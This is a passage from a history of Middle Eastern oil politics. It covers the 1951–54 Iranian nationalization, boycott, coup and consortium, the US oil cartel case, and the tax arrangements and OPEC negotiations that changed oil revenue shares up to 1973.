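There is better evidence that governments depended on their companies. British officials got most of their technical information about oil from BP and Shell. From 1959 they met the heads of both companies in secret every month, at meetings code-named "tea parties." The Treasury, the Ministry of Power and the Foreign Office wanted different things, and Kuiken finds that they often settled their disputes by adopting the companies' position. Their reviews of oil policy in the 1960s all concluded that the existing arrangements were best.

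The US government was no better equipped. GAO's *Issues Related To Foreign Sources Of Oil For The United States* (1974) found that the State Department's fuels and energy office had a staff of four. The department carried messages between companies and producing countries during the 1971 and 1972 negotiations but took no substantive part in them.

Governments depended on the companies for information but did not always do what the companies wanted. Roosevelt refused Aramco's request for a loan in 1941, and the Justice Department later investigated the majors as a cartel. France went further against CFP, which it partly owned. In 1945 it set up a separate state oil agency, which found oil in Algeria. The French government later made refiners take some of their crude from countries that used the franc. In practice that meant Algerian oil, which cost more than the Middle Eastern oil that CFP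 mostly produced.

Home governments and their oil companies usually agreed, because both wanted home companies to control plentiful foreign oil. When they disagreed, neither could simply command the other. The companies decided where the oil went, and the governments decided which companies got diplomatic help and what the law at home required.

### What the shares added

The British government could buy fuel without owning shares, since the Admiralty had already drafted a supply contract. Texaco's chairman had offered the US government cheap oil without selling it any shares. France used regulation to influence what its refiners bought, including those in which it owned no shares.

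Owning shares in Anglo-Persian gave Britain part of the profits and a veto over any sale of the company. Churchill feared Shell, and the veto let the government block a sale to it, which a fuel contract could not have done. In France, the state's votes helped Mercier overcome shareholders who were protecting their business with foreign refiners. *The Purchase of the British Government's Shares in the British Petroleum Company* identifies another gain for Britain, a material stake in Persia, where it was trying to contain rival powers.

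That stake could also become a burden. Bamberg, quoted by Petrini, finds it contradictory that a majority owner "denied itself the right to interfere" in decisions that could closely affect it. The company negotiated with Iran over its concession without the government. When those talks failed and Iran nationalized the oil in 1951, the British government had to defend a company whose bargaining position it had not chosen.

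## Iran from 1951 to 1954: nationalization, boycott, coup and consortium

*External enforcement* is pressure by a company's home state, up to military force, that makes a host state keep its contract with the company. Iran is the fullest example in the history of oil. Britain and the major oil companies first stopped Iran from selling the oil it had nationalized. After the 1953 coup, a consortium of Western companies took control of the industry, while Iran kept the legal title.

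### The quarrel with Anglo-Iranian

Under the 1933 agreement, part of Anglo-Iranian's payment to Iran depended on the company's dividends, which were paid from profits after British tax. A British tax increase left less for shareholders and so could also reduce Iran's payment. The British government also collected dividends on the stake it had bought in 1914. Brew (2019) notes in *The Collapse Narrative* that Iran's royalties lagged behind both the company's profits and the tax it paid to Britain.

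Iran still depended heavily on income from the company. Robert Carr, the economic counselor at the US embassy, estimated that without nationalization the company would have brought the Iranian government about £50 million in the year from March 1951. Royalties made up £28 million of this, and the rest came from taxes, customs duties and the government's gain on exchanging the company's sterling. The embassy put the total at 40 percent of the state budget, and the company also supplied around 60 percent of Iran's foreign exchange.

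In 1947 the Iranian parliament told the government to renegotiate. According to *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*, the terms the company agreed to in July 1949 were better than those of any other producing country in the region. They soon looked less generous, because companies elsewhere in the Middle East began paying about half of their profits in 1950. That year a parliamentary commission recommended rejecting the agreement. Its chairman was Mohammed Mossadegh, an elderly aristocrat who led the nationalists.

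The company refused to go further, and the British government backed it. In March 1951 a supporter of nationalization assassinated the prime minister, and parliament voted unanimously to nationalize the industry. Mossadegh became prime minister, and the shah signed the law on May 1. A new National Iranian Oil Company was to produce and sell the oil.

### How the boycott worked

In 1950 Iran was the world's fourth-largest oil producer and the largest exporter in the Middle East. By September 1951 its oil exports had fallen to zero.

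Anglo-Iranian's British staff left the refinery at Abadan during 1951, but finding buyers and tankers outside the majors' control was a greater problem for Iran. Anglo-Iranian placed notices in leading newspapers threatening to sue anyone who took oil it regarded as stolen. It sued over a cargo aboard the tanker *Rose Mary*, and a British court in Aden ruled that the oil still belonged to the company, even though the buyer had paid Iran for it. Anyone who shipped Iranian oil through a port under British jurisdiction now risked losing the cargo.

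Howard Page, who had coordinated Exxon's Middle Eastern business, later denied to a Senate subcommittee that his company had taken part in a boycott. He said Exxon had not been buying Iranian oil before 1951, so it had no reason to start. That was true, but in 1947 Exxon had signed a contract to buy large amounts of oil from Anglo-Iranian, with deliveries due to begin in 1952. Anglo-Iranian could supply the oil from either Iran or Kuwait. The subcommittee's history accepts that Exxon feared both a lawsuit and a precedent for its own concessions.

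The majors replaced the lost Iranian oil with oil from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, and the market had recovered by early 1952. American independents were interested in Iranian oil, but most kept away while the dispute lasted. The CIA later estimated that Iran could produce and export at most 74,000 barrels a day without the majors, little more than a third of what Anglo-Iranian had produced there in 1943, during the war. The Soviet Union was unlikely to rescue Iran's exports because it had only 28 tankers.

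The boycott did less damage inside Iran than its planners had hoped. Agriculture made up 80 percent of the economy, and the harvests were good. The government cut imports, promoted non-oil exports and printed enough money to increase the amount in circulation by a fifth between July 1952 and January 1953. Brew thinks an economy without oil might have worked if Mossadegh had been able to keep political order.

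### Offers that failed on control and on money

The first attempts at a settlement failed because Britain would not give up control of the industry. American mediators at first tried to restore Anglo-Iranian as the sole concessionaire. President Truman sent Averell Harriman to Tehran, but the talks he helped start collapsed after the British announced their position and Mossadegh publicly rejected it. Mossadegh also refused later American proposals, which accepted nationalization in principle but left the British in charge of the oil.

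By late 1952 the argument had moved to compensation. Britain wanted payment for lost future income as well as for property, which could mean more than forty years of earnings because the 1933 concession would have run until 1993. Mossadegh wanted to pay only for the refinery and other physical assets. An editors' note to Byroade's *Proposal to Organize a Coup d’état in Iran* describes an American compromise, which Mossadegh received coolly. Under this plan, a board appointed by the International Court of Justice would set the sum, and the board could follow an existing nationalization law, such as the one Britain had used for its own coal mines.

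In February 1953 Britain and the United States made a joint offer that, in a phrase Brew quotes, would have left Iran "master of its industry," but it still required arbitration over compensation. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told colleagues that Iranians feared an award at The Hague would keep them in economic bondage to Britain for years. The final disagreement was therefore about money, but for Mossadegh it was also about control, because a large debt could have taken away much of the independence that the rest of the offer gave Iran.

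Besides compensation, Britain was concerned about its prestige, which Dulles thought was harder to satisfy than any financial claim. He also did not consider the February terms the last possible offer.

### From the first refusal to the coup

For decades neither government acknowledged its part in the coup. The State Department's official record of the period, published in 1989 in its *Foreign Relations of the United States* series, left it out. The series' chief outside adviser resigned in protest, and Congress passed a law requiring a thorough and accurate record. A new volume did not appear until June 2017, according to the National Security Archive (2017), a private research group that collects declassified documents. That volume still lacked two documents about the British approach. *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, Iran, 1951–1954, Second Edition* (2018) includes them.

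Henry Byroade, the assistant secretary of state responsible for the region, wrote one of them on November 26, 1952. In October the British had thought a coup impractical because they could not find a suitable Iranian to lead it. They still had no candidate, but British intelligence now reported that an organization in Iran could carry one out. The British embassy told the Americans that a coup was probably the best chance to save the country.

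Byroade advised against planning a coup. Doing so would rule out open American aid to Mossadegh, which he suspected was one reason the British had suggested it, and would weaken the attempt to reach an oil settlement. Even a successful coup might not produce a better government, and it could turn people across the Middle East and South Asia against the United States.

The two sides met on December 3. The State Department's *British Proposal to Organize a Coup d’état in Iran* records that Paul Nitze, the department's head of policy planning, suggested that Britain's Iranian contacts first run a test campaign against the communist Tudeh Party and Ayatollah Kashani, a cleric who opposed any deal with the oil companies. A British diplomat replied that the contacts would probably not be interested in an operation that left Mossadegh in office. The Americans declined to act for the time being,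 partly because Truman's administration was about to leave office, but agreed to keep the idea in mind.

President Eisenhower took office in January 1953 and at first considered helping Mossadegh. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 135th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records that on March 4 Dulles listed buying Iranian oil and supporting Mossadegh's government among the ways to gain time. Eisenhower said that if he had $500 million to spend in secret, he would send $100 million of it to Iran at once. The council agreed to explore whether Britain would let the United States restart the Iranian oil industry.

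A week later the council dropped that idea. Dulles reported that Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, had told him he could not survive in office if the Americans even sent technicians to Abadan. The council decided not to offer to buy any Iranian oil, but it still allowed for modest aid to keep the existing government going.

Brew dates the decision to stage a coup to March or April. In late February, Mossadegh had tried to strip the shah of his remaining powers. The American ambassador, Loy Henderson, had openly supported the monarchy and concluded that further oil talks were pointless. The US government released money for covert operations in early April, and preparations for the coup, code-named TPAJAX, were under way by June.

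The planners chose Fazlallah Zahidi, a former general, to replace Mossadegh. A CIA assessment described him as anxious to settle the oil dispute, and the planners intended to hand him a draft agreement once his government was secure. The State Department's director for Iranian affairs advised against any public statement linking the change of government to oil.

It took months to persuade the shah to cooperate. In mid-August he dismissed Mossadegh by decree, but the attempt failed and the shah fled the country. On August 19 rival crowds fought in Tehran, and army units loyal to the shah and Zahidi captured Mossadegh after a long battle at his house. The CIA gave Zahidi about $1 million left over from the operation, and Washington added an emergency grant of $45 million. Much less is known about Britain's part because its intelligence services have released few documents.

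### Oil, communism and the example to other hosts

Historians who emphasize communism can point to the March 4 meeting, where Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA and the secretary's brother, warned that communists could take power if Mossadegh died or fell. He expected the rest of the Middle East, with some 60 percent of the world's oil reserves, to follow. But the CIA had infiltrated the Tudeh and knew the party was not ready to challenge the government. Gasiorowski, who has long seen fear of communism as the main American motive, concluded from the new documents that there was no strong evidence of an approaching takeover. The British also had a reason to stress the danger, since they knew it worried Washington.

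Abrahamian, another historian, argues that the coup was necessary to restore Western control of Iranian oil and discourage nationalization elsewhere. There is little evidence in the documents that American companies wanted Iran's oil for themselves. Eisenhower observed on March 4 that there was no market for it unless other producers cut back. According to Brew, the administration did not consult the companies in early 1953. When it asked them to enter Iran after the coup, an Exxon vice president wrote that his company had no particular commercial interest in doing so. Page later admitted that Exxon did have a defensive interest, because it feared that the Soviet Union might obtain Iranian oil and dump it on the world market.

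The evidence is stronger that American officials worried about the example to other host states. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 136th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records Eisenhower's doubts about a separate deal with Mossadegh, which he feared could set an example with very grave effects on American oil concessions in other countries. His defense secretary warned that buying the oil would help destroy what was left of the sanctity of contracts. In December 1953, after the coup, the council instructed officials to avoid any precedent in Iran that could harm American interests in Middle Eastern oil.

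Brew argues instead that officials feared a general collapse, in which Iran would run out of money, its government would weaken and the communists would gain by default. Few of them could say when this would happen or what it would look like, and several of their own reports showed the economy coping. They also worried that Kashani would succeed Mossadegh. Brew's account fits the timing well, because hopes for an oil settlement had faded by March and the quarrel with the shah made Iran look less stable.

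Fear of communism and collapse in Iran made the problem urgent for Washington, but does not by itself explain why it chose a coup. If Iran's main problem was a lack of oil revenue, the United States could have bought its oil. Dulles thought it would probably not be difficult to get results from Iran if the British were out of the negotiations. But his government ruled out buying the oil because this would have humiliated Britain and might have encouraged other host states to challenge existing concessions.

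### The consortium

With Mossadegh gone, the companies still had to make room for Iranian oil in a market that did not need it. The British and American governments would have preferred Anglo-Iranian to return alone, but American officials expected Iranians to react violently if it did. Herbert Hoover Jr., Dulles's special representative, therefore asked the five American majors to join a consortium. Aramco's owners went to the Saudi king, who agreed to let them limit the growth of their production in his country but insisted that they take no more Iranian oil than the arrangement required.

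The Justice Department's antitrust staff wanted to bring in American companies that had little other Middle Eastern oil, because they would have had more reason to compete on price. Hoover preferred the majors, which had customers abroad and could reduce output elsewhere. When the independents complained, he persuaded each American major to give up one percentage point. Eleven independents qualified and together asked for 36 percent, but they received 5. Senator Frank Church later asked Page whether their inclusion had been window dressing, and Page agreed that it had.

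| Company | Proposed share (percent) | Final share (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Anglo-Iranian (BP) | 40 | 40 |
| Shell | 14 | 14 |
| Exxon | 8 | 7 |
| Mobil | 8 | 7 |
| Socal | 8 | 7 |
| Texaco | 8 | 7 |
| Gulf | 8 | 7 |
| Compagnie Française des Pétroles | 6 | 6 |
| American independents | 0 | 5 |

Iran's nationalization law remained in force, so the state formally owned the oil and the installations, but the consortium controlled production and sales. For the next twenty years, Western companies decided how much Iranian oil reached the market. Iran was to receive about half of the profits, as other host countries in the region already did. Dulles had said that a settlement would require a "partial negation" of nationalization, and Henderson told the shah much the same. One Iranian oil official regarded the offer as an ultimatum that Iran would get no agreement and no aid unless it accepted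 foreign control.

The Iranian parliament ratified the agreement in October 1954. Britain had helped to remove a hostile government and restore company control, but Anglo-Iranian now held only 40 percent of an industry it had once controlled alone. American companies, which had produced no oil in Iran before 1951, held another 40 percent. The agreement was very unpopular in Iran and, together with the coup, tied the shah's government to foreign influence.

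### The cartel case

While the Truman administration was trying to enlist the majors in Iran, its Justice Department was investigating them for running a cartel. Truman had ordered a grand jury investigation in June 1952, and prosecutors subpoenaed 21 companies, including all seven majors. In October Secretary of State Dean Acheson told other officials that only the majors and Anglo-Iranian had enough tankers to move large amounts of Iranian oil. The attorney general replied that it would be very hard to enlist the majors while continuing the case.

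The dispute reached the National Security Council on January 9, 1953. The State Department's *Security and International Issues Arising From the Current Situation in Petroleum*, written with the Defense and Interior Departments, argued that a criminal trial would damage foreign policy and described American oil operations as, in practice, instruments of that policy. The three departments also hoped that a civil suit could avoid a trial and the sensational disclosures it might bring. The Department of Justice answered that cartel agreements were private treaties made for profit, and that the government should make its own decisions about national security. It warned that companies could delay a civil case for years, while a grand jury could get the facts much faster.

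Truman sided with the State Department. Leonard Emmerglick, the lead prosecutor, recalled the president telling him that he had decided with great reluctance, and only on General Omar Bradley's assurance that national security required it. In his letter to the attorney general, Truman (1953) made the change conditional on the companies agreeing to produce the documents already under subpoena.

The Justice Department filed its civil suit in April. State Department records list only the five American majors as defendants, although BP and Shell had also received subpoenas. On August 6, less than two weeks before the coup, the National Security Council allowed officials to put national security ahead of enforcing antitrust law against Western oil companies in the Middle East.

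According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 178th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), Attorney General Herbert Brownell said on December 30 that the council's Iran policy was contrary to the antitrust laws. He expected it to require new legislation. The companies told Hoover that pressing the suit would harm their negotiations, and Hoover warned of grave consequences if the talks stopped. On January 21, 1954, Brownell advised Eisenhower that the consortium plan would not in itself violate the law.

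The administration could instead have used the Defense Production Act, which allowed the president to approve a voluntary agreement among companies and protect them from prosecution. The attorney general would then have had to report to Congress every three months on the agreement's effects on competition. Emmerglick later inferred that the administration avoided the act to keep Congress out of the matter, although officials had briefed nine congressional leaders in January and none had objected.

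In September a government lawyer pointed out that antitrust law contained no exception for national security, but Brownell felt he had already committed himself. He accepted that approving the consortium contradicted the cartel case, and that prosecutors would have to focus on marketing instead of control over production. The government had just helped the same companies share and regulate the output of a major producing country, so it could hardly attack similar arrangements elsewhere. Kaufman concludes in *Oil cartel case* that American ideas of national security destroyed most of the suit's value.

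### Did investors learn of the coup in advance?

Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011), in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, looked for signs that secret decisions about coups had leaked to the stock market. They studied five countries where the CIA had tried to change a government that had seized, or in the Congo threatened, the property of a listed multinational: Iran, Guatemala, the Congo, Cuba and Chile. They identified 22 secret events from declassified timelines, mostly decisions to approve, fund or cancel an operation. They measured each company's *abnormal return*, the part of its share price change that wider market movements did not explain.

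Because the companies had lost different fractions of their assets, the economists scaled the results to a hypothetical company that had lost everything. Its shares would have risen by an average of 9.4 percent in the four days after an approval and 13.4 percent after sixteen days. Approvals of operations that governments later canceled also raised share prices, so investors were probably not just reacting to signs of an imminent coup.

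For Iran, the study uses three approvals of the coup in 1953: by the CIA and British intelligence on June 19, by Winston Churchill on July 1 and by Eisenhower on July 11. It estimates that shares in a fully nationalized company would have gained 7.4 percent over four days after each approval. Anglo-Iranian had lost property worth 31 percent of its market value, so its shares would have gained about 2.3 percent each time. The study attributes 87 percent of the total gain from the coup to these approvals and the rest to the first day of the new government.

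That last figure is probably too high. It adds up three thirteen-day returns, but the approvals were less than two weeks apart, so some days are counted more than once. The Iranian result is also less secure than the average for all five countries. When the researchers allowed for a general rise in the share price during the weeks around the approvals, the four-day effect fell to 3.6 percent and was no longer statistically significant. This is a severe test when the events are so close together, but it leaves open whether investors reacted to the approvals or to something else that summer. However, the effect grew when the researchers excluded every day on which the *New York Times* mentioned Iran and Mossadegh together.

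Dube and colleagues could not identify who bought the shares, how the information reached them, or whether the companies' potential gains influenced the governments' decisions. They cite a claim by Kermit Roosevelt, the CIA officer who met with Anglo-Iranian, that the company had proposed the initial plan for the coup. Share prices cannot confirm or refute his claim, because an investor could profit from knowing about the decision to stage a coup without knowing who had first suggested it.

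## How oil income was divided, and how OPEC changed the division

The half share that the consortium offered Iran in 1954 had been introduced in the Middle East only four years earlier. Before 1950, the region's governments mostly received a fixed royalty for each ton or barrel. A government could easily check this payment by measuring the oil, but the payment did not rise with the price. Saudi Arabia received about 34 cents a barrel from Aramco, however much Aramco earned.

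Venezuela was the first large exporter to get half of the oil companies' profits. During the Second World War it used the Allies' need for its oil to win better terms, and in 1948 it passed a law that guaranteed the government at least half. Exxon, Shell and Gulf all produced oil in Venezuela, so it was hard for them to argue in the Middle East that an equal split would ruin them.

### The equal split and the American taxpayer

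In November 1950, after asking Aramco for more money for two years, King Ibn Saud decreed an income tax. His finance minister, Abdullah Suleiman, had hired an American tax expert to help. Aramco objected that the tax violated its 1933 concession. According to Time's *Foreign Trade Half Half*, Suleiman replied that even rich nations like the United States had to raise taxes now and then. On December 30 the two sides agreed to divide the profits equally.

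Terry Duce of Aramco gave the State Department the company's 1950 figures in confidence, and Funkhouser (1951) recorded them in *Memorandum of Conversation*. Aramco made $226 million after expenses but before paying any government. Royalties, rents and duties gave Saudi Arabia $66 million of that, or 29 percent. A new 20 percent tax on the remaining $160 million added $32 million. A second tax added $12 million, just enough to bring the Saudi total to $110 million, half of the $220 million left after $6 million in US tax.

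Saudi Arabia could have raised its royalty instead, but Aramco had a strong reason to prefer an income tax. American tax law treated a royalty as a business cost, so an extra dollar of royalty reduced a company's US tax by only part of a dollar. The *foreign tax credit*, however, let a company subtract the income tax it paid abroad from its US tax bill, dollar for dollar.

In this invented example, a company earns $100 before paying any government, and the US tax rate is 50 percent. The company pays the host state a royalty of $30, and the state now wants $20 more.

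| | Old royalty of $30 | Royalty raised to $50 | Royalty of $30 plus income tax of $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state receives | $30 | $50 | $50 |
| Income taxable in the US | $70 | $50 | $70 |
| US tax before the credit | $35 | $25 | $35 |
| Foreign tax credit | $0 | $0 | $20 |
| US Treasury receives | $35 | $25 | $15 |
| Company keeps | $35 | $25 | $35 |

If the host state raises the royalty, the company and the US Treasury each lose $10. If it charges an income tax instead, the company loses nothing and the Treasury loses the full $20.

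Aramco's figures fit the last column. Its two Saudi income taxes came to $44 million, and Duce said that they virtually eliminated its US taxes. He did not explain the remaining $6 million. If Aramco still owed that amount in US tax after the credit, it would have owed about $50 million without the Saudi taxes, and the US Treasury would therefore have paid for the whole increase.

Other American companies in the Middle East quickly made similar arrangements. Gulf reorganized its entire business in Kuwait to qualify for the credit. By 1953 the Treasury was losing about $200 million a year, according to *Proposed Treasury Action on Auditing Aramco Tax Statements* (Byroade, 1953). Treasury officials thought the arrangement was legal, but they were reluctant to take sole responsibility for it and wanted to consult congressional leaders.

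The State Department wanted to keep the tax credit. *Proposed Treasury Action re Auditing Aramco Tax Statements* (Funkhouser and Eakens, 1953) records its officials' view that changing it could have serious economic and political repercussions abroad. Byroade added that refusing the credit might achieve nothing, because host governments could make the companies incorporate locally, beyond the reach of US tax. The department's legal adviser wanted the matter settled "as quietly as possible."

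Petrini credits Assistant Secretary of State George McGhee, a Texan who had made his fortune in oil, with persuading the Treasury. The arrangement gave Saudi Arabia more money and left the companies' profits intact, without requiring Congress to vote for foreign aid. But the credit could not exceed the US tax due on the foreign income, so once a host state took about as much as the United States would have, the company or its customers had to pay any further increase.

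### How the price cuts of 1959 and 1960 led to OPEC

During the 1950s the companies came to calculate the host state's half from the posted price, using a simple formula:

Government take per barrel = tax rate × (posted price − cost)

The company still paid a royalty, usually an eighth of the posted price, but it counted the royalty as part of the tax. If the formula gave 83 cents and the royalty was 22 cents, the company owed another 61 cents in income tax.

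In 1957 the companies raised posted prices after the Suez Canal closed. The posted price of Arabian Light, the main Saudi grade, was then $2.08 a barrel. The companies cut it to $1.90 in February 1959 and to $1.80 in August 1960, because independents and the Soviet Union were selling oil for less. *Government Revenues per Barrel in the OPEC-Countries* (Tamboezer, 1974) assumes a production cost of 11 cents a barrel and a marketing allowance of 2 percent of the posted price. On those assumptions, the cuts had the following effect.

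| | Before February 1959 | After the first cut | After the second cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price | $2.08 | $1.90 | $1.80 |
| Production cost and marketing allowance | $0.15 | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| Taxable profit | $1.93 | $1.75 | $1.65 |
| Government take at 50 percent | $0.96 | $0.88 | $0.83 |

The government lost nearly 14 cents of income per barrel, or about a seventh. The companies argued that posted prices had to follow the market. But the market price could fall while the posted price stayed the same, in which case the company bore the whole loss. By cutting the posted price too, the company passed about half the loss to the host government, which had no say in the decision.

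Saudi Arabia's oil revenue rose by 10 percent between 1957 and 1960, but only because its exports rose by 29 percent. Its government was selling more of an exhaustible resource for less per barrel, and it could not plan a budget when a few company executives could change its income without warning.

In September 1960 Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela met in Baghdad and founded OPEC. Their first resolution called on members to restore prices to their level before the cuts and to make the companies keep them stable. Tamboezer points out that the real goal was to restore government income per barrel. This could be done by changing the tax instead of the posted price.

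### What OPEC gained in the 1960s

The companies never again cut the posted price of Arabian Light below $1.80, but they did not restore it either. OPEC's main success of the decade was a change in how the companies counted the royalty. From 1964 they treated it as a cost, like wages or drilling, and paid income tax on what was left:

Government take per barrel = royalty + tax rate × (posted price − cost − royalty)

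For Arabian Light, the royalty was 22.5 cents. Deducting it from taxable profit reduced the income tax by about 11 cents, but the government now received the full royalty on top of the tax, for a net gain of about 11 cents. The companies took most of this back by demanding a discount of 8.5 percent from the posted price before they calculated the tax. After two years of negotiation, the government's take rose from 83 cents to 88 cents.

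The discount shrank over the next few years, and in 1968 the companies agreed to end it by 1972. Other allowances would last until 1975, when the whole 1968 agreement would be worth about 6 cents a barrel. By 1970 the take on Arabian Light was 91 cents, still less than before the first price cut. Higher prices for manufactured goods had also reduced what the money could buy.

OPEC had little power to demand a larger share of oil income because the world had plenty of oil and its members wanted to sell more of it. In 1965 OPEC tried and failed to set production programs for its members. Iran and other producers resisted limits on the growth of supply. Governments also remembered that when Mossadegh governed Iran, the majors had replaced Iranian oil with oil from neighboring countries.

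Besides securing small increases in government income, OPEC helped protect that income from falling market prices. Tamboezer cites an estimate by the economist M. A. Adelman that the market value of Persian Gulf crude fell from about $1.50 a barrel in 1960 to $1.23 in May 1967. If the posted price had fallen with it under the old formula, the government would have received about 55 cents a barrel, but it received 89 cents on Arabian Light. OPEC may not deserve all the credit for the difference, but the companies had learned in 1960 that another cut in the posted price could provoke a reaction from the producing countries.

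Resources' *OPEC Victories in 1971* explains that the government's tax had become a fixed charge of 80 to 90 cents a barrel at the Persian Gulf. Falling market prices therefore reduced only the companies' profits. In the Eastern Hemisphere, outside the communist countries, the seven majors earned 77 cents a barrel in 1957 and paid governments 78 cents. In 1970 they earned 34 cents and paid 87 cents. The companies' share had fallen from about half to roughly 28 percent, even though the official tax rate was still 50 percent.

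### Libya and Occidental, 1970

Libya had opened its territory to many independents to find oil quickly. At first they had an advantage over the majors, because they paid tax on the price they received while the majors paid on the higher posted price. The majors offered Libya the improved royalty terms of 1964 on the condition that it tax every company the same way. Libya did so in a 1965 law, and its average revenue rose from 63 cents a barrel in 1964 to 84 cents in 1965. According to Sampson's *Libyan Ultimatum*, the independents never forgave the majors.

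By 1969 Libya was supplying a quarter of western Europe's oil. The oil contained little sulfur and did not have to pass through the Suez Canal, which had been closed since the 1967 war. That September a group of young officers led by Colonel Muammar Qaddafi overthrew the king. The new government asked for about 40 cents more a barrel. James Akins, the State Department's oil expert, told several major oil companies that the demand was fair, but Exxon would not agree to more than 5 cents.

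In May 1970 a bulldozer in Syria damaged Tapline, the pipeline that carried Saudi oil to the Mediterranean, and the Syrian government would not allow repairs. More oil had to travel around Africa, which tied up tankers for much longer. At about the same time, Libya ordered Occidental, which depended on Libyan oil, to reduce production from 680,000 barrels a day to 500,000. The official reason was conservation, and many oilmen thought Occidental was pumping fast enough to harm the field. But the cuts also put pressure on the company to pay more.

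Armand Hammer, the head of Occidental, went to Exxon in July. He said he could resist only if he had another source of crude, and he wanted to buy it at close to cost. Kenneth Jamieson of Exxon offered him oil at the normal price for outside customers, which was too expensive for Hammer. He settled in September. The posted price of Libyan oil rose by 30 cents, with another 2 cents a year for five years, and Occidental's tax rate rose from 50 to 58 percent.

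Shell refused similar terms, and Libya stopped all of the company's exports. Shell gave in a few weeks later, after Socal and Texaco had settled. Most companies accepted a tax rate of about 55 percent.

The posted price of Libya's standard grade rose from $2.23 to $2.53 a barrel. With a production cost of 30 cents and a royalty of one-eighth, and ignoring discounts, the government's take rose from about $1.10 to $1.37 at a tax rate of 55 percent. Occidental's higher tax rate gave Libya about $1.43. In a few months, Libya had gained more per barrel than OPEC had won for Saudi Arabia in ten years.

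Other exporters then asked for the same tax rate. Venezuela raised its rate to 60 percent without negotiating and gave its government the power to set the export values used for tax. In December 1970 OPEC met in Caracas and demanded a minimum tax rate of 55 percent, higher posted prices and an end to discounts. Libya soon asked for another 50 cents a barrel. The companies called this *leapfrogging*, because each government used the latest settlement elsewhere as the starting point for its own demand.

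### The companies try to bargain together

On January 11, 1971, representatives of 23 oil companies met in the New York office of John McCloy, a lawyer who represented all seven majors and many independents. They wrote to OPEC that they would negotiate only a joint settlement with all the producing governments. They also secretly agreed that no company would settle with Libya without the others' consent, and that if Libya cut one company's output, the others would share the loss. Armand Hammer of Occidental had asked Exxon for this kind of help six months earlier.

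Such cooperation raised antitrust problems, but the Justice Department gave the companies a letter that in effect promised not to interfere. President Nixon also sent Under Secretary of State John Irwin to Iran, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait to express concern that oil might be cut off.

Irwin's visit weakened the companies' position. The Shah and his finance minister, Jamshid Amouzegar, argued that moderate governments could not restrain Libya, and that a joint negotiation would commit everyone to Libya's demands. They persuaded the American ambassador, Douglas MacArthur II, to recommend separate talks. George Piercy of Exxon, one of the companies' two chief negotiators, learned when he arrived in Tehran that his government had undercut the letter to OPEC. He appealed to Ahmed Zaki Yamani, the Saudi oil minister, who told him, "You know you cannot take a shutdown."

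The companies settled for "separate but necessarily connected" negotiations. One team stayed in Tehran to bargain with the six Gulf exporters while Piercy went to Tripoli. Henry Schuler, who represented the independent Bunker Hunt, protested that this gave up the common front, but only one other company supported him.

In Tehran the companies offered to raise posted prices by 15 cents, and the governments asked for 54 cents. The talks broke down at the beginning of February. OPEC's members then threatened to legislate new terms and to embargo any company that had not accepted them by February 15. On February 12 Piercy told Western diplomats that the companies had "collapsed" and met virtually all of OPEC's demands, according to the State Department's *Oil Situation (Briefing by Companies)* (1971).

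### The Tehran and Tripoli agreements, 1971

The Tehran agreement of February 14 raised posted prices by 35 cents, with a little more for some grades, and ended all discounts. It fixed the tax rate at 55 percent and provided for further price increases until 1975. For Arabian Light, the calculation was now:

| | 1970 | After the Tehran agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Posted price | $1.80 | $2.18 |
| Royalty of 12.5 percent | $0.225 | $0.272 |
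| Profit taxed, after cost, royalty and any discounts | $1.366 | $1.798 |
| Tax rate | 50 percent | 55 percent |
| Income tax | $0.683 | $0.989 |
| Government take | $0.91 | $1.26 |

At the old tax rate the take would have been $1.17, so about three quarters of the increase came from the higher price and the end of discounts. The sums were still tiny for an American motorist. State Department analysts calculated in *OPEC Oil* (1971) that the first increase, which they put at 28 cents a barrel above the improved terms of late 1970, was about 0.7 cents a gallon.

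In return, the Gulf governments promised that for five years they would not ask for more, even if other exporters got better terms. They also promised not to support certain demands from other OPEC members, including any for an unreasonable freight premium. The analysts reported that some oilmen already doubted the agreement would last.

The assurances did not cover oil that Iraq and Saudi Arabia sent to the Mediterranean by pipeline. Both countries joined Algeria in supporting Libya and threatened to stop Mediterranean exports if the companies rejected its terms. The Saudis also feared that if they stayed out, Palestinian guerrillas would attack their pipeline.

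The Libyans refused to meet the companies as a group until they chose a German company's representative to speak for the rest. He and Andrew Ensor of Mobil bargained for seven hours until the two sides were only two cents apart. The Libyan minister, Major Abdul Salam Jalloud, said he could not accept $3.29 because it sounded much lower than $3.30.

The Tripoli agreement of April 2 brought the posted price to about $3.45 a barrel, including premiums for low sulfur and a short voyage. At a 55 percent tax rate, Libya's take was about $1.93 a barrel, up from $1.10 before it confronted Occidental. Western Europe got much of its oil from the Mediterranean, so the agreement could not be treated as a local exception.

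The stability that was meant to last five years ended within five months. On July 12 the consortium in Iran accepted three more demands for revenue, including port dues, according to a note to MacArthur in *Telegram From the Embassy in Iran to the Department of State*. The United States then let the dollar lose value, which reduced what exporters could buy with their oil income. Two agreements in Geneva, in January 1972 and June 1973, raised posted prices to compensate. By August 1973 Arabian Light had a posted price of $3.07 and a take of $1.80, not counting the income that some governments now received as part owners.

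### The price decisions of October and December 1973

In the summer of 1973, market prices were rising toward the posted price and sometimes exceeded it, so the Tehran terms no longer looked generous to the exporters. The Gulf governments opened new talks with the companies in Vienna on October 8, two days after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. The companies offered a 15 percent increase in the posted price, but the governments rejected it.

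On October 16, 1973, the six Gulf exporters raised the posted price themselves, to $5.11 a barrel. GAO quotes a company estimate that this would increase payments to governments from about $1.75 to $3.00 a barrel, close to what the formula gives. In December the six met in Tehran and raised the posted price again, to $11.65 from the start of 1974. The governments' take on Arabian Light was now about $7.00 a barrel.

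| Date | What changed | Posted price | Tax rate | Government take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1959 | Price before the cuts | $2.08 | 50% | $0.96 |
| August 1960 | Second price cut | $1.80 | 50% | $0.83 |
| 1964 | Royalty becomes a deductible cost | $1.80 | 50% | $0.88 |
| 1970 | Smaller discounts | $1.80 | 50% | $0.91 |
| February 1971 | Tehran agreement | $2.18 | 55% | $1.26 |
| January 1972 | First Geneva agreement | $2.48 | 55% | $1.44 |
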